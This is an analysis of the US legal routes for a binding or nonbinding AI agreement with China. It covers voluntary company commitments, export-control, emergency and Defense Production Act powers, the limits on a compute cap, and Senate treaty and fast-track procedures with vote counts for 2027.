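If a president's promise to China depends on private companies, he can ask them to cooperate. On 29 September 2026, days after Xi left Washington, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

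These steps serve a domestic purpose, but the same arrangement could support an international promise. Suppose the president promised to warn China of any serious incident within a day. Each company could promise to report such incidents to the White House within 12 hours, and its safety team would decide which events met the agreed definition. Officials would pass the warning to Beijing, and the company's auditor would compare its reports with its internal records. The United States could start this without a statute. Shared testing could work similarly if companies let the government pass on some of their results.

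The accord is weakest when a company refuses to cooperate. A developer that hasn't joined has no obligations to the government under it, and a member that doesn't report an embarrassing incident breaks only a voluntary promise. The auditor might notice, but may be reluctant to speak up because the company is its client. Public pressure could still work on a handful of famous companies that want government contracts, and reporting an incident is a much smaller burden for them than halting a product.

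A voluntary compute cap would require far more of companies. A company that stopped at the cap would fall behind any rival that kept going, so each would want proof that the others had stopped. If they agreed among themselves to limit training, they could also face antitrust suits. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval did not protect oil companies that had fixed prices. Separate promises to the government would carry less legal risk but would give each company less assurance about its rivals.

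### When a nonbinding promise is enough

A nonbinding commitment is attractive mainly because it is quick to make. The two governments held their first AI dialogue and announced the incident channel in the same month, with no vote that a hostile senator could delay. The 1961 limit on arms agreements does not apply either. Because a government can easily leave such an arrangement, it may be more willing to try one with a rival it distrusts.

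MacCarthy and Schonander go further and argue that the US–China dialogue should have experts exchange methods for testing and controlling models, rather than aim at a binding treaty or even shared norms. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful and make no concessions in return. They contrast this with the views of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. Such agreements could begin with a political declaration, but once an American company refused to accept the constraint, officials would need legal power over the company.

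Critics of nonbinding commitments can point to the second round of talks that governments promised in 2024 and did not hold. A new president could close the incident channel without giving notice or a reason. Defenders can reply that a president can also withdraw from most binding agreements unilaterally, so legal form protects the other country less than it might hope. But binding agreements usually require notice of withdrawal, and a country that breaks one owes the other side a remedy. That difference could matter over several years, although how long each kind of promise lasts in practice is a separate question.

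For incident alerts, this weakness is tolerable. Each country wants to receive warnings, so each has a reason to keep sending them, and if one stops, the other loses information but has not given up any capability. Human control of nuclear launches is similar, since neither government wants a machine to start a war. The weakness is a serious problem for a compute cap, because a country that kept to the cap while the other cheated could lose its lead, and American companies could lawfully ignore it. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that when the administration wanted to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, it sent the company an export-control order rather than relying on goodwill, and Anthropic withdrew public access in response.

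## Existing statutes that could support an executive agreement on AI

The order that Anthropic received in June 2026 was based on export-control law, one of several statutes that already give the executive branch some power over AI companies. A president who wants a binding agreement with China without asking Congress for a vote would have to base it on statutes like this one.

Each statute raises two questions, which people often treat as one. The first is whether the president may take a certain action at home, such as blocking chip sales to a list of countries. The second is whether the president may promise a foreign government to keep taking it. Having the power to act does not settle whether the president may make that promise. For example, Congress lets the Commerce Department restrict exports partly so that officials can tighten or loosen controls as circumstances change. A promise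 to hold the controls steady for five years uses the same power but limits officials' ability to adjust them.

### From the power to act to the power to promise

Courts assessing presidential power usually start with Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Jackson divided presidential actions into three categories. When Congress has authorised an action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest, because it includes whatever Congress can delegate. When Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden the action, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on events and on how Congress has behaved. When the action goes against the will of Congress, the president can rely only on constitutional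 powers that Congress cannot limit. Jackson put Truman's seizure in this last category because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents this power in labour disputes.

The Supreme Court applied these categories to an executive agreement in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free the American hostages in Tehran, President Carter had promised to end American companies' lawsuits against Iran and move their claims to an international tribunal. The Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) authorised the president to cancel court orders that tied up Iranian assets. It found no statute that authorised suspending the claims, but upheld the suspension because Congress had long accepted similar settlements.

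In *Executive Agreements+* (2016), the law professors Daniel Bodansky and Peter Spiro argue more broadly that a statute can support an agreement without mentioning agreements, as long as the agreement complements what the statute already does. In such cases, Congress has already chosen the policy, and matching promises from other countries advance that policy's aim. One of their examples is the Minamata Convention on mercury pollution, which the United States joined in 2013 without a vote in Congress. The State Department explained that existing law let the country meet the convention's requirements.

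Critics reply that Congress can approve a policy without wanting to make it an obligation to other countries. Congress could repeal a mercury rule without international consequences before the United States joined an agreement on mercury, but repeal afterwards might put the country in breach. The theory also has no obvious limit, since federal statutes deal with almost every subject. Defenders can answer that Congress loses little, because it remains free to repeal the rule and the president remains free to withdraw from the agreement. Presidents have relied on similar reasoning for some trade agreements made without a vote in Congress.

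Even if Bodansky and Spiro are right, their theory covers only promises that US law already lets the government keep. Chip denial fits reasonably well, but a training cap does not. Congress has never adopted a policy of limiting the size of the models American companies may train, so the agreement would have no existing policy to complement.

### Export controls and chip denial

The Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4801–4852), which became law in August 2018, has no expiry date. It lets the executive branch control exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Officials can also list foreign buyers and uses that threaten national security.

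The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the best statutory basis for a promise to deny chip exports. Its statement of policy, in section 4811, includes restricting exports to fulfil the country's "declared international obligations". Section 4817 directs the secretary of state to propose US controls on emerging technologies to the multilateral export-control groups. Neither passage expressly authorises a new binding agreement, but Congress evidently expected officials to coordinate controls with other governments. That would probably put the promise in or close to the first category of Justice Jackson's Youngstown concurrence, in which the president acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation.

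A court would probably accept the domestic side as well. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but blocking chip exports doesn't require an inventive reading of the statute. Section 4821 also exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual procedures for making rules and challenging them in court.

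The act mostly does not regulate activity inside the United States, but it does treat releasing technology or source code to a foreign national there as an export. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, dated 12 June, barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic cut off all users because it had no way to admit only US citizens. The department let some vetted users back into Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later.

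HSF Kramer describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, meaning the most capable models that exist and those close to them. It is debatable whether letting someone query a model counts as releasing technology to them. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so its case did not settle the question. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue.

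Even if read broadly, export control law would not cover training itself. An American company that trained a huge model with an American team and kept it in-house would export nothing. A company with foreign researchers might need licences for them, which could slow a training run but would not limit its size.

### The affiliates rule and its one-year suspension

Export controls have already formed one side of a bargain with China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that US companies generally need a licence to supply. On 30 September 2025 it published the "affiliates rule", which extended those restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. China announced broad controls on rare earths on 9 October.

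After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, China agreed to suspend its October controls worldwide in exchange for a one-year suspension of the US affiliates rule, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) made the US suspension by rule, effective from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026.

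When the year ended, the bureau extended the suspension of the affiliates rule by two months, to 10 January 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The notice cites the Export Control Reform Act as its authority and does not mention a promise to China. The bureau did not have to seek public comment, and it classed the change as "not significant". It could have let the rule return without breaking any US statute.

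China responded with similarly short extensions. It extended its suspension of export controls on 16 US entities for two months from 10 November, a decision that Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes to an eighth round of trade talks. It did the same for some tariffs, port fees and measures against 11 other companies, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that later that month China extended a separate suspension, on gallium, germanium and other materials, to 27 January 2027. Chinese experts whom Ma interviewed thought the extensions could reassure businesses, but urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage.

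Both governments kept these suspensions in place for the full year through ordinary administrative decisions, so a promise based on a statute can work. But renewal two months at a time would be a poor basis for an AI agreement, because companies plan data centres years ahead. The bargain was also easy to keep, since the United States only had to refrain from using a power. Denying chips would require officials to maintain restrictions on companies that want to sell them, and Congress could change the rules by passing the chip-export bills before it.

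### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

IEEPA (50 U.S.C. 1701 and following) is permanent, but a president can use it only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president may then regulate, block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Before 2018, presidents ran export controls under IEEPA for years while the older export statute had lapsed, so IEEPA could serve as a second legal basis for denying chip exports. It could also support limits on foreign customers who rent American data centres to train models.

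In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on most of the world. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act does not give the president that power. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the act. The Court pointed out that the act's long list of powers does not include tariffs or duties, which Congress has named expressly when delegating power over them. It also described *Dames & Moore*, the Iran case, as exceedingly narrow.

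The six justices disagreed about the reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which the president needs clear authorisation from Congress to exercise powers of vast economic and political significance. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the Court as split into three camps, with the dissenters as the third.

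An AI agreement would reopen the question of whether the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs, on which no majority formed. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts refused to exempt tariffs, because the Constitution gives that power to Congress alone, but he left open "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". A president carrying out an agreement with China would argue that regulating AI is one of those other powers. Opponents would reply that regulating American industry is also a job for Congress.

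A training cap would also be hard to justify under IEEPA because the act requires a foreign threat, and the danger may come from models that American companies build in the United States. The president could answer that the threat is China's AI development, and that China will restrain it only if the United States caps training at home. Government lawyers would still have to find a foreign interest in the property, perhaps a company's overseas investors or customers. The Court summarised the act's powers as tools for sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic ones "engaged in foreign commerce", which hardly describes a company training a model in Texas for its own use.

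### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (50 U.S.C. 4501 and following) lets the president steer industry for national defence, a term that Congress has widened to include critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived them that November until the end of January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The service's 2026 update records a further extension to 30 September 2026.

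The latest extension appears to run to 11 December 2026. That date comes from *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), an August draft of part of a temporary spending bill. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and became law in early September. A separate bill would extend the act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. A foreign government would have reason to doubt a long-term promise that depends on powers Congress renews for months at a time.

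The Defense Production Act is most useful for incident alerts, because section 4555 lets the president obtain information from companies by regulation or subpoena. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI apparently relied on that section to make developers report the training of very large models and the results of safety tests, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) consider the main public objections to this use of the act legally dubious, including the objection that it concerns production and not restriction.

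A president could require companies to report serious incidents in the same way. The statute's wording is broad and a reporting duty is a modest use of it, so the rule would have a good chance of surviving in court. A company might still object that Congress wanted the information for American defence, not to share with China. Section 4555 protects information that a company supplies in confidence, unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. Officials might need that determination before sharing such information with China.

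The same section lets US officials inspect a company's premises and property, which could provide a partial legal basis for inspecting data centres. It does not give foreign inspectors this right, and the constitutional limits on searches still apply.

Section 4511 comes closer to authorising a training cap. It lets the president put defence contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities. A government lawyer could argue that rationing chips among AI companies is a form of allocation. But the act lets the president control the general civilian market only when a material is scarce and essential to defence, and the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption. A cap would have a different purpose, because it would leave chips idle even if nobody else needed them.

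A voluntary cap has better support. Section 4558, which is exempt from the expiry date, lets companies make agreements under government supervision to help provide for the national defence, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. It could protect AI companies that agreed with each other to limit training, if the attorney general found that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The president would have to show that holding back American models serves national defence, which many in Congress would dispute.

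### Statutes on research, science and the military

Other statutes deal with cooperation more directly but give officials no power over unwilling companies. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 (15 U.S.C. 9401 and following) coordinates federal AI research until the start of 2031. It supports work with "strategic allies" on assessing AI systems, which would help a shared-testing agreement with Britain but not one with China. A companion provision directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop voluntary standards for AI. The institute could share its testing methods abroad, but the provision does not let it require a developer to hand over a model.

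Under 22 U.S.C. 2656d, the secretary of state coordinates and oversees major science and technology agreements. This implies that the executive branch makes such agreements, and presidents have made many, including one with China in 1979. The statute could therefore support an agreement to exchange AI testing methods. But when the United States and China renewed the 1979 agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, so an exchange with China on AI testing would need a new agreement.

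Congress can also forbid cooperation of this kind. In 2011 it barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the ban could not stop the science office from conducting diplomacy for the president. The executive branch therefore claims some authority to negotiate even in Jackson's third category, though not to spend freely.

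Recent defence authorisation acts are relevant mainly to agreements on human control of military force. Section 1638 of the act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could cite this section to support a promise about nuclear launches, because Congress has endorsed the substance of that promise. The section does not cover other major uses of force.

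Congress has mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons. Section 251 of the 2024 defence act requires notice of changes to the Pentagon's directive on them, and section 1066 of the 2025 act requires reports on their approval and deployment. The 1961 limit on arms agreements is a bigger obstacle to a promise about these weapons than the major questions doctrine, because a court would be reluctant to review how a president commands the armed forces. Congress could lift that limit in the next defence act. By mid-October 2026, the House had passed its version of the act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

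| Statute | Status in early December 2026 | Promise it could support | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Permanent | Chip denial | Domestic chip sales and training |
| IEEPA | Permanent, but requires a declared emergency | Chip denial; limits on foreign customers of US data centres | Activity with no foreign interest; tariffs |
| Defense Production Act | Most powers apparently end on 11 December unless Congress renews them | Incident alerts; inspection by US officials; a voluntary cap | A compulsory cap; foreign inspectors |
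| National AI Initiative Act | Runs to the start of 2031 | Shared testing with allies | Cooperation with China; unwilling companies |
| 22 U.S.C. 2656d | Permanent | Exchange of testing methods | Unwilling companies |
| Defence authorisation acts, 2024 and 2025 | In force | Human control of nuclear launches | Other major uses of force |

### Executive Order 14409 and consent

On 2 June 2026 President Trump set up a review of advanced models without using any statute to compel companies. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that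 nothing in the section on this review authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

Developers can legally decline to take part in the review or to hand over a model, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. HSF Kramer doubts that the choice is free in practice, because the government can threaten export controls at short notice. The firm also cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. But cooperating does not guarantee that a developer will avoid export controls. Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model and still received the June export-control order.

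The order could help the United States keep a promise of shared testing, but it covers only cyber capabilities. This scope reflects the order's concern with AI as an emerging attack vector, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it. The order also provides for confidentiality and the protection of intellectual property, so officials would probably again need a developer's agreement before sharing results with China. A later president could revoke the order.

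### Whether any statute permits a training cap

No statute now clearly permits the president to cap the compute that private firms use for training. Even before the tariff ruling, Bullock and colleagues concluded that existing powers could not support a complete system for licensing the creation and release of frontier models. Their deliberately broad list of powers includes 47 U.S.C. 606(c), a provision of the Communications Act of 1934 for shutting down electronic devices in an emergency. They suggest it might extend to computers, but think the government is unlikely to use it. Its wording concerns radio stations and devices suitable as long-range navigational aids, so it fits data centres poorly.

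The tariff ruling makes the more plausible routes harder. A president could claim that the power to ration chips under the Defense Production Act, or to regulate foreign-linked property under IEEPA, includes the power to limit AI training across a leading industry. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would probably demand clearer words from Congress. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson would ask what the existing words ordinarily mean, which was enough for them to reject the tariffs. If all three dissenters supported the president this time, a cap on training would still need two more votes.

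The president could impose the cap indirectly by requiring companies that sell AI to the government to respect it. Most leading developers want federal contracts, but a company could avoid the cap by giving them up, and a court might block the requirement. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that procurement law probably did not let President Biden require contractors to have their workers vaccinated.

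A lasting compulsory cap would need a new act of Congress, but a president might impose a cap without that and benefit from the slowness of the courts. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A cap might also survive for months, which could matter in a sudden emergency. But China would be making concessions in return for a rule that American companies would have strong reasons to challenge and a good chance of defeating.

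## Winning approval in Congress: procedures and vote counts

A compulsory training cap would need a new act of Congress, which normally requires 60 senators to end debate. A treaty requires 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, the Democratic caucus (the party's senators and the independents who sit with them) will have 56 seats. If it stays united, it will need four Republicans to pass the act and 11 to approve a treaty. Congress has at times approved trade agreements through a faster procedure that requires only a simple majority, but that procedure expired in 2021 and did not cover agreements on AI safety or arms.

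### The treaty procedure

The president sends the signed treaty to the Senate, which refers it to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can report it favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or it can do nothing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains. A treaty the committee does not report stays before it indefinitely, whereas bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress. If the committee has reported a treaty but the full Senate has not finished considering it by the end of that Congress, the committee must report it again in the next one.

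Once the committee has reported a treaty, the majority leader can move to bring it to the floor, and opponents cannot delay that motion by debating it. Senators may first amend the treaty's text, although they often agree unanimously to skip this stage. If they amend the text, the president has to persuade the other government to accept the new wording.

The Senate then turns to the resolution of ratification, the document by which it gives its consent. Senators can no longer change the treaty's text, but they can attach conditions, such as reservations and understandings. An understanding states how the United States interprets a provision. In the example agreement with China, senators might add a reservation that keeps inspectors out of private data centres, or an understanding that missile defence does not count as "major military force". Each condition needs only a simple majority, so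 51 senators could attach one that China would refuse, even though approving the treaty takes 67.

The final vote on a treaty requires two-thirds of the senators present and voting. Opponents can also refuse to end debate, in which case supporters need 60 votes for cloture before the final vote. This seldom adds much difficulty, because a treaty with 67 supporters already has enough votes for cloture.

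Even under a treaty, the compute cap and private inspections would need a statute, so their supporters would have to win a two-thirds vote in the Senate and then pass a bill through both houses.

### Approval by both houses

Congress can approve a congressional-executive agreement through either a bill or a joint resolution, which have the same legal force once the president signs them. A joint resolution suits simple approval, and Congress used one for the 1972 Interim Agreement with the Soviet Union. A bill would suit an AI agreement better, because one bill could approve the agreement, make oversized training runs a crime and fund an agency to detect them.

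Such a bill would probably go to several committees in each house, since it would deal with foreign relations, commerce, criminal law and perhaps the armed forces. On the House floor, a simple majority can limit debate and amendments and then pass the bill. In the Senate, opponents can usually force one cloture vote on taking up the bill and another on ending debate on it. Both houses must pass identical text before the president can sign it. Any amendment could leave the United States with a law that does not match what China agreed to.

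One exception to the 60-vote rule is budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets bills on spending and taxes pass with 51 votes. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) explains the strict limits on what these bills can include. Congress might be able to use reconciliation to pay for inspectors or the American share of a joint testing body, but a ban on large training runs would almost certainly fall outside the limits because it is regulation.

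### How fast-track guaranteed trade agreements a vote

Trade negotiators faced the problem of amendments in the 1970s. Since 1934 Congress had let presidents cut tariffs by agreement within set limits. When talks moved on to other barriers, such as health standards and customs procedures, Congress was unwilling to let presidents change US law on these subjects without it. Other governments did not want to make their final concessions if Congress could then rewrite the deal. In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress promised presidents a prompt vote without amendments if they met certain conditions. This procedure became known as fast-track and has officially been called Trade Promotion Authority since 2002.

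*Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements* (Beth 2016) describes the expedited procedure Congress used for these bills. When the president submitted a bill to carry out a trade agreement, party leaders in each house had to introduce it. Committees had up to 45 session days to consider the bill, after which it moved to the floor whether or not they had acted. Each house then had up to 15 session days to hold a final vote, with at most 20 hours of debate and no amendments. The whole process could take no more than 90 session days. Because the statute limited debate, supporters did not need 60 senators for cloture.

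In return, the president had to involve Congress throughout the negotiations. Under the 2015 version, the president had to notify Congress 90 days before opening talks and 90 days before signing, and publish the text 60 days before signing. Negotiators had to pursue goals that Congress had written into the statute. They also had to consult the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee, which handle tax and trade, along with special advisory groups of members. By custom, the two committees held a "mock markup", where they debated and amended a draft of the bill before the president submitted it. The president did not have to accept their changes.

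Going ahead without the committees was risky, however. In April 2008 President George W. Bush submitted a trade agreement with Colombia before they had held a mock markup, and two days later the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend fast-track for it. Congress did not approve the agreement until October 2011. Each house can change its rules at any time, so fast-track could never guarantee a vote. Even so, Congress eventually approved every agreement that presidents submitted under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022).

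The lower threshold mattered for only a few trade agreements. In the final Senate votes listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024), only the agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic received fewer than 60 votes, passing 55 to 45. NAFTA (61 to 38) and the agreement with Oman (62 to 32) also fell short of the two-thirds needed for a treaty, Oman by one vote. Some senators might have voted differently under another procedure, but most of these agreements had enough support to pass under any of the three.

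Congress has only ever granted fast-track authority for limited periods. It lapsed from 1994 to 2002 and from 2007 to 2015, and the latest grant expired on 1 July 2021. Congress appears not to have renewed it. Renewing it in the old form would not help an AI agreement much, because it covered tariffs and other trade barriers, and a compute cap is not a trade barrier.

Congress could create a similar procedure for AI, but the statute creating it would also need 60 votes in the Senate. The 2015 grant passed the Senate by 60 to 38 and the House by 218 to 208, after an earlier attempt in the House had failed. Supporters of an AI agreement would therefore still need four Republican senators, but they would need them earlier, when their support might be easier to win. A senator can support guaranteeing a vote on an agreement without promising to vote for it. China would also know, before making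 its final concessions, that the Senate would vote on the agreement as negotiated. Opponents might fight hardest over the procedure, since they could still block it with 41 votes.

### Trade deals without approval, and the Taiwan law

Presidents have also made many binding trade agreements that Congress never voted on. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) calls them "hybrid" agreements because they seem to rest partly on statutes and partly on the president's own powers. Researchers have counted 1,225 of them. One of them, a 2019 digital trade agreement with Japan, covers data flows and source code, which are closely related to AI. The first Trump administration made it without saying which law allowed it to do so. Other recent deals are not binding. For example, the main text of Trump's 2025 trade deal with Britain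 states that it is not a legally binding agreement.

The Biden administration justified some of its trade agreements by citing 19 U.S.C. 2171, which gives the US Trade Representative lead responsibility for trade negotiations. That statute does not mention concluding agreements, and it may only divide work among officials. In December 2022, 21 senators from both parties objected that the administration was confusing the power to carry out a trade agreement with the power to make one, which they said belonged to Congress.

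Six months later, on 1 June 2023, the United States and Taiwan signed an agreement on customs procedures, regulation and corruption. The Biden administration said the agreement could take effect without a vote in Congress. Congress passed a law approving it anyway, without recorded dissent, as Cogan (2023) recounts in *The United States and Taiwan Sign Trade Agreement and Congress Enacts Law*. The law states that the president "lacks the authority to enter into binding trade agreements absent approval from Congress". It also bars any later agreement under the same initiative with Taiwan from taking effect until Congress approves it by statute.

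President Biden signed the law on 7 August but said he would treat some of its provisions as nonbinding. One barred US negotiators from sending proposals to Taiwan while Congress was reviewing them, and another made members of Congress part of the US delegation. Biden argued that these interfered with the president's power to negotiate. Cogan does not list the requirement that Congress approve later agreements among Biden's objections.

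The law applies only to Taiwan, but the senators' argument would also apply to a promise to deny chips to other countries, because export restrictions regulate foreign commerce. A president who made that promise under existing export law could face the same objection. Congress could also pass a similar law requiring its approval for any AI agreement with China. The Taiwan law gives supporters of an AI agreement some encouragement, because Congress approved the text within ten weeks of its signing. But the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, and a single objection would have sent it through the slower procedure.

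### The numbers in January 2027

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in the November 2026 elections. Mary Peltola's victory in Alaska, the last race to be called, brought their caucus to 56 (Altimari and Lesniewski 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). Republicans will hold the other 44 seats.

The table shows how many Republicans would have to vote yes if all 100 senators voted. The right-hand column would apply only if Congress had first created a fast-track procedure for AI.

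| Democratic caucus members voting no | Republicans needed for a treaty (67 votes) | Republicans needed for cloture (60 votes) | Republicans needed under fast-track (51 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 17 | 10 | 1, or none if the vice president breaks a tie in favour |
| 10 | 21 | 14 | 5 |
| 15 | 26 | 19 | 10 |

The political scientist Gregory Wawro doubts that all the Democrats will vote "in lockstep" (quoted in Greene 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*). Several of the new senators are moderates from states that usually vote Republican. Any agreement before January 2029 would also be President Trump's, which could attract Republicans and put off some Democrats. If 15 members of the Democratic caucus rejected a Trump deal with China, approving it as a treaty would require votes from more than half of the Republicans.

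Absences can lower the number of votes needed to approve a treaty, but not the number needed for cloture, the procedure for ending a filibuster (the tactic of blocking a vote by refusing to end debate). A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators who vote, so every three opponents who stay away reduce the number of votes required by two. If three Republican opponents were absent, 65 votes would be enough, and a united Democratic caucus would need nine Republicans instead of 11. A Republican who was unwilling to vote for a treaty could therefore help it by missing the vote. Cloture needs three-fifths of the whole Senate however many senators turn up. With 12 or more opponents absent, the treaty itself would need fewer than 60 votes, but supporters would still need 60 to end a filibuster.

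The House will be easier. Democrats have won 260 seats to the Republicans' 173 (Commander 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The other two seats are in Louisiana and go to runoffs on 12 December (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). A bill needs 218 votes if all 435 members take part, so an AI agreement could pass without any Republican votes even if 42 Democrats opposed it. By comparison, the Central America trade agreement passed the House in 2005 by 217 votes to 215.

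### Whether the 60-vote rule will last

The Constitution sets the two-thirds requirement for treaties, but the 60-vote requirement is only a Senate rule. A majority could get around it by voting to set a new precedent. If every Republican opposed the change, Democrats could lose five of their 56 votes and still pass it. Losing a sixth would produce a 50–50 tie, and the vice president, who breaks ties, is a Republican.

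Democrats disagree about whether to end the filibuster. Chuck Schumer, whom they re-elected as leader on 1 December, has not said whether he would support this, while his defeated rival, Chris Van Hollen, wants to end it. Mesa thinks a decision is unlikely before the 2028 election because, even without the filibuster, Trump could veto most of what Democrats passed. That reasoning would not apply to an AI agreement Trump had negotiated, but Democrats seem unlikely to make so large a change mainly to help him pass one.

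In October 2026 the Republican Steve Daines and the Democrat Jeff Merkley made a more modest proposal, to let bipartisan bills that have cleared committee pass the Senate by a simple majority, according to Krakoff's *Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to "Save the Senate"* (2026), a press release from Merkley's office. An AI agreement with a few Republican supporters on the relevant committee might then need only 51 votes on the floor. But the change would need 67 votes to pass, and its sponsors want the Senate to vote on it before Daines retires in January.

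### What only the president can start

Neither procedure can begin without the president. The Senate cannot consider a treaty that the president has not submitted, and Congress cannot approve an agreement that nobody has negotiated. In the Taiwan law, Congress approved an agreement that the president had never submitted to it, but US officials had already signed that agreement. Congress could also authorise an AI agreement in advance and set its terms, but the president could decline to negotiate it. If Congress passed a compute cap without any agreement, the cap would bind American companies but would not limit what China could train.

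Trump also keeps the veto until January 2029. Congress can override it with two-thirds of those voting in each house, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If every member of their caucus voted to override, Democrats would need 30 Republicans in the House, or 28 if they won both Louisiana seats, and 11 in the Senate. A president would be very unlikely to veto approval of his own agreement, so an override would matter mainly if Congress added conditions he rejected, such as a limit on his power to withdraw.

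### Can an act of Congress replace a treaty?

The long-running dispute over whether congressional-executive agreements and treaties are interchangeable would matter most if an AI agreement had 60 to 66 supporters in the Senate. That would be enough to pass an act but not to approve a treaty if all 100 senators voted. Opponents would then have a strong reason to insist that the agreement must be a treaty.

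Opponents of approving international agreements by ordinary act argue that the Constitution's framers wrote one procedure for treaties and deliberately made it difficult. If a president can choose an ordinary act whenever the votes for a treaty are missing, they say, the two-thirds requirement protects nobody. The Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe argued along these lines in the 1990s, during the debate over NAFTA and the World Trade Organization. The law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued instead that the country had settled the matter in the 1940s, when Congress and the president accepted agreements approved by both houses as a full alternative to treaties. Defenders of these agreements add that the treaty clause does not say its procedure is the only one, and that approval by both houses involves more elected representatives.

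A middle view is that the answer depends on the subject. Most scholars and officials accept congressional-executive agreements on trade, because the Constitution gives Congress power over tariffs and foreign commerce. The Congressional Research Service notes that a trade treaty might even be more questionable, since it would bypass the House. On this view, chip denial and a cap on civilian training could go through both houses, because they regulate commerce. A limit on how the armed forces use AI is more difficult because it affects the president's role as commander in chief, though the Constitution also gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them.

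Even for a military limit, the case for using an act is fairly strong. The 1961 arms control law permits it, and Congress approved the Interim Agreement that way. The Senate's declarations that it will consider such limits only as treaties do not repeal that law, but they could still lose the bill votes. A senator who liked the agreement but wanted to protect the Senate's role might refuse to vote for cloture. When supporters need only four Republicans, losing one or two over the choice of form could defeat the bill. The president could avoid this by putting only the military limit in a treaty, but that part would then need 67 votes.

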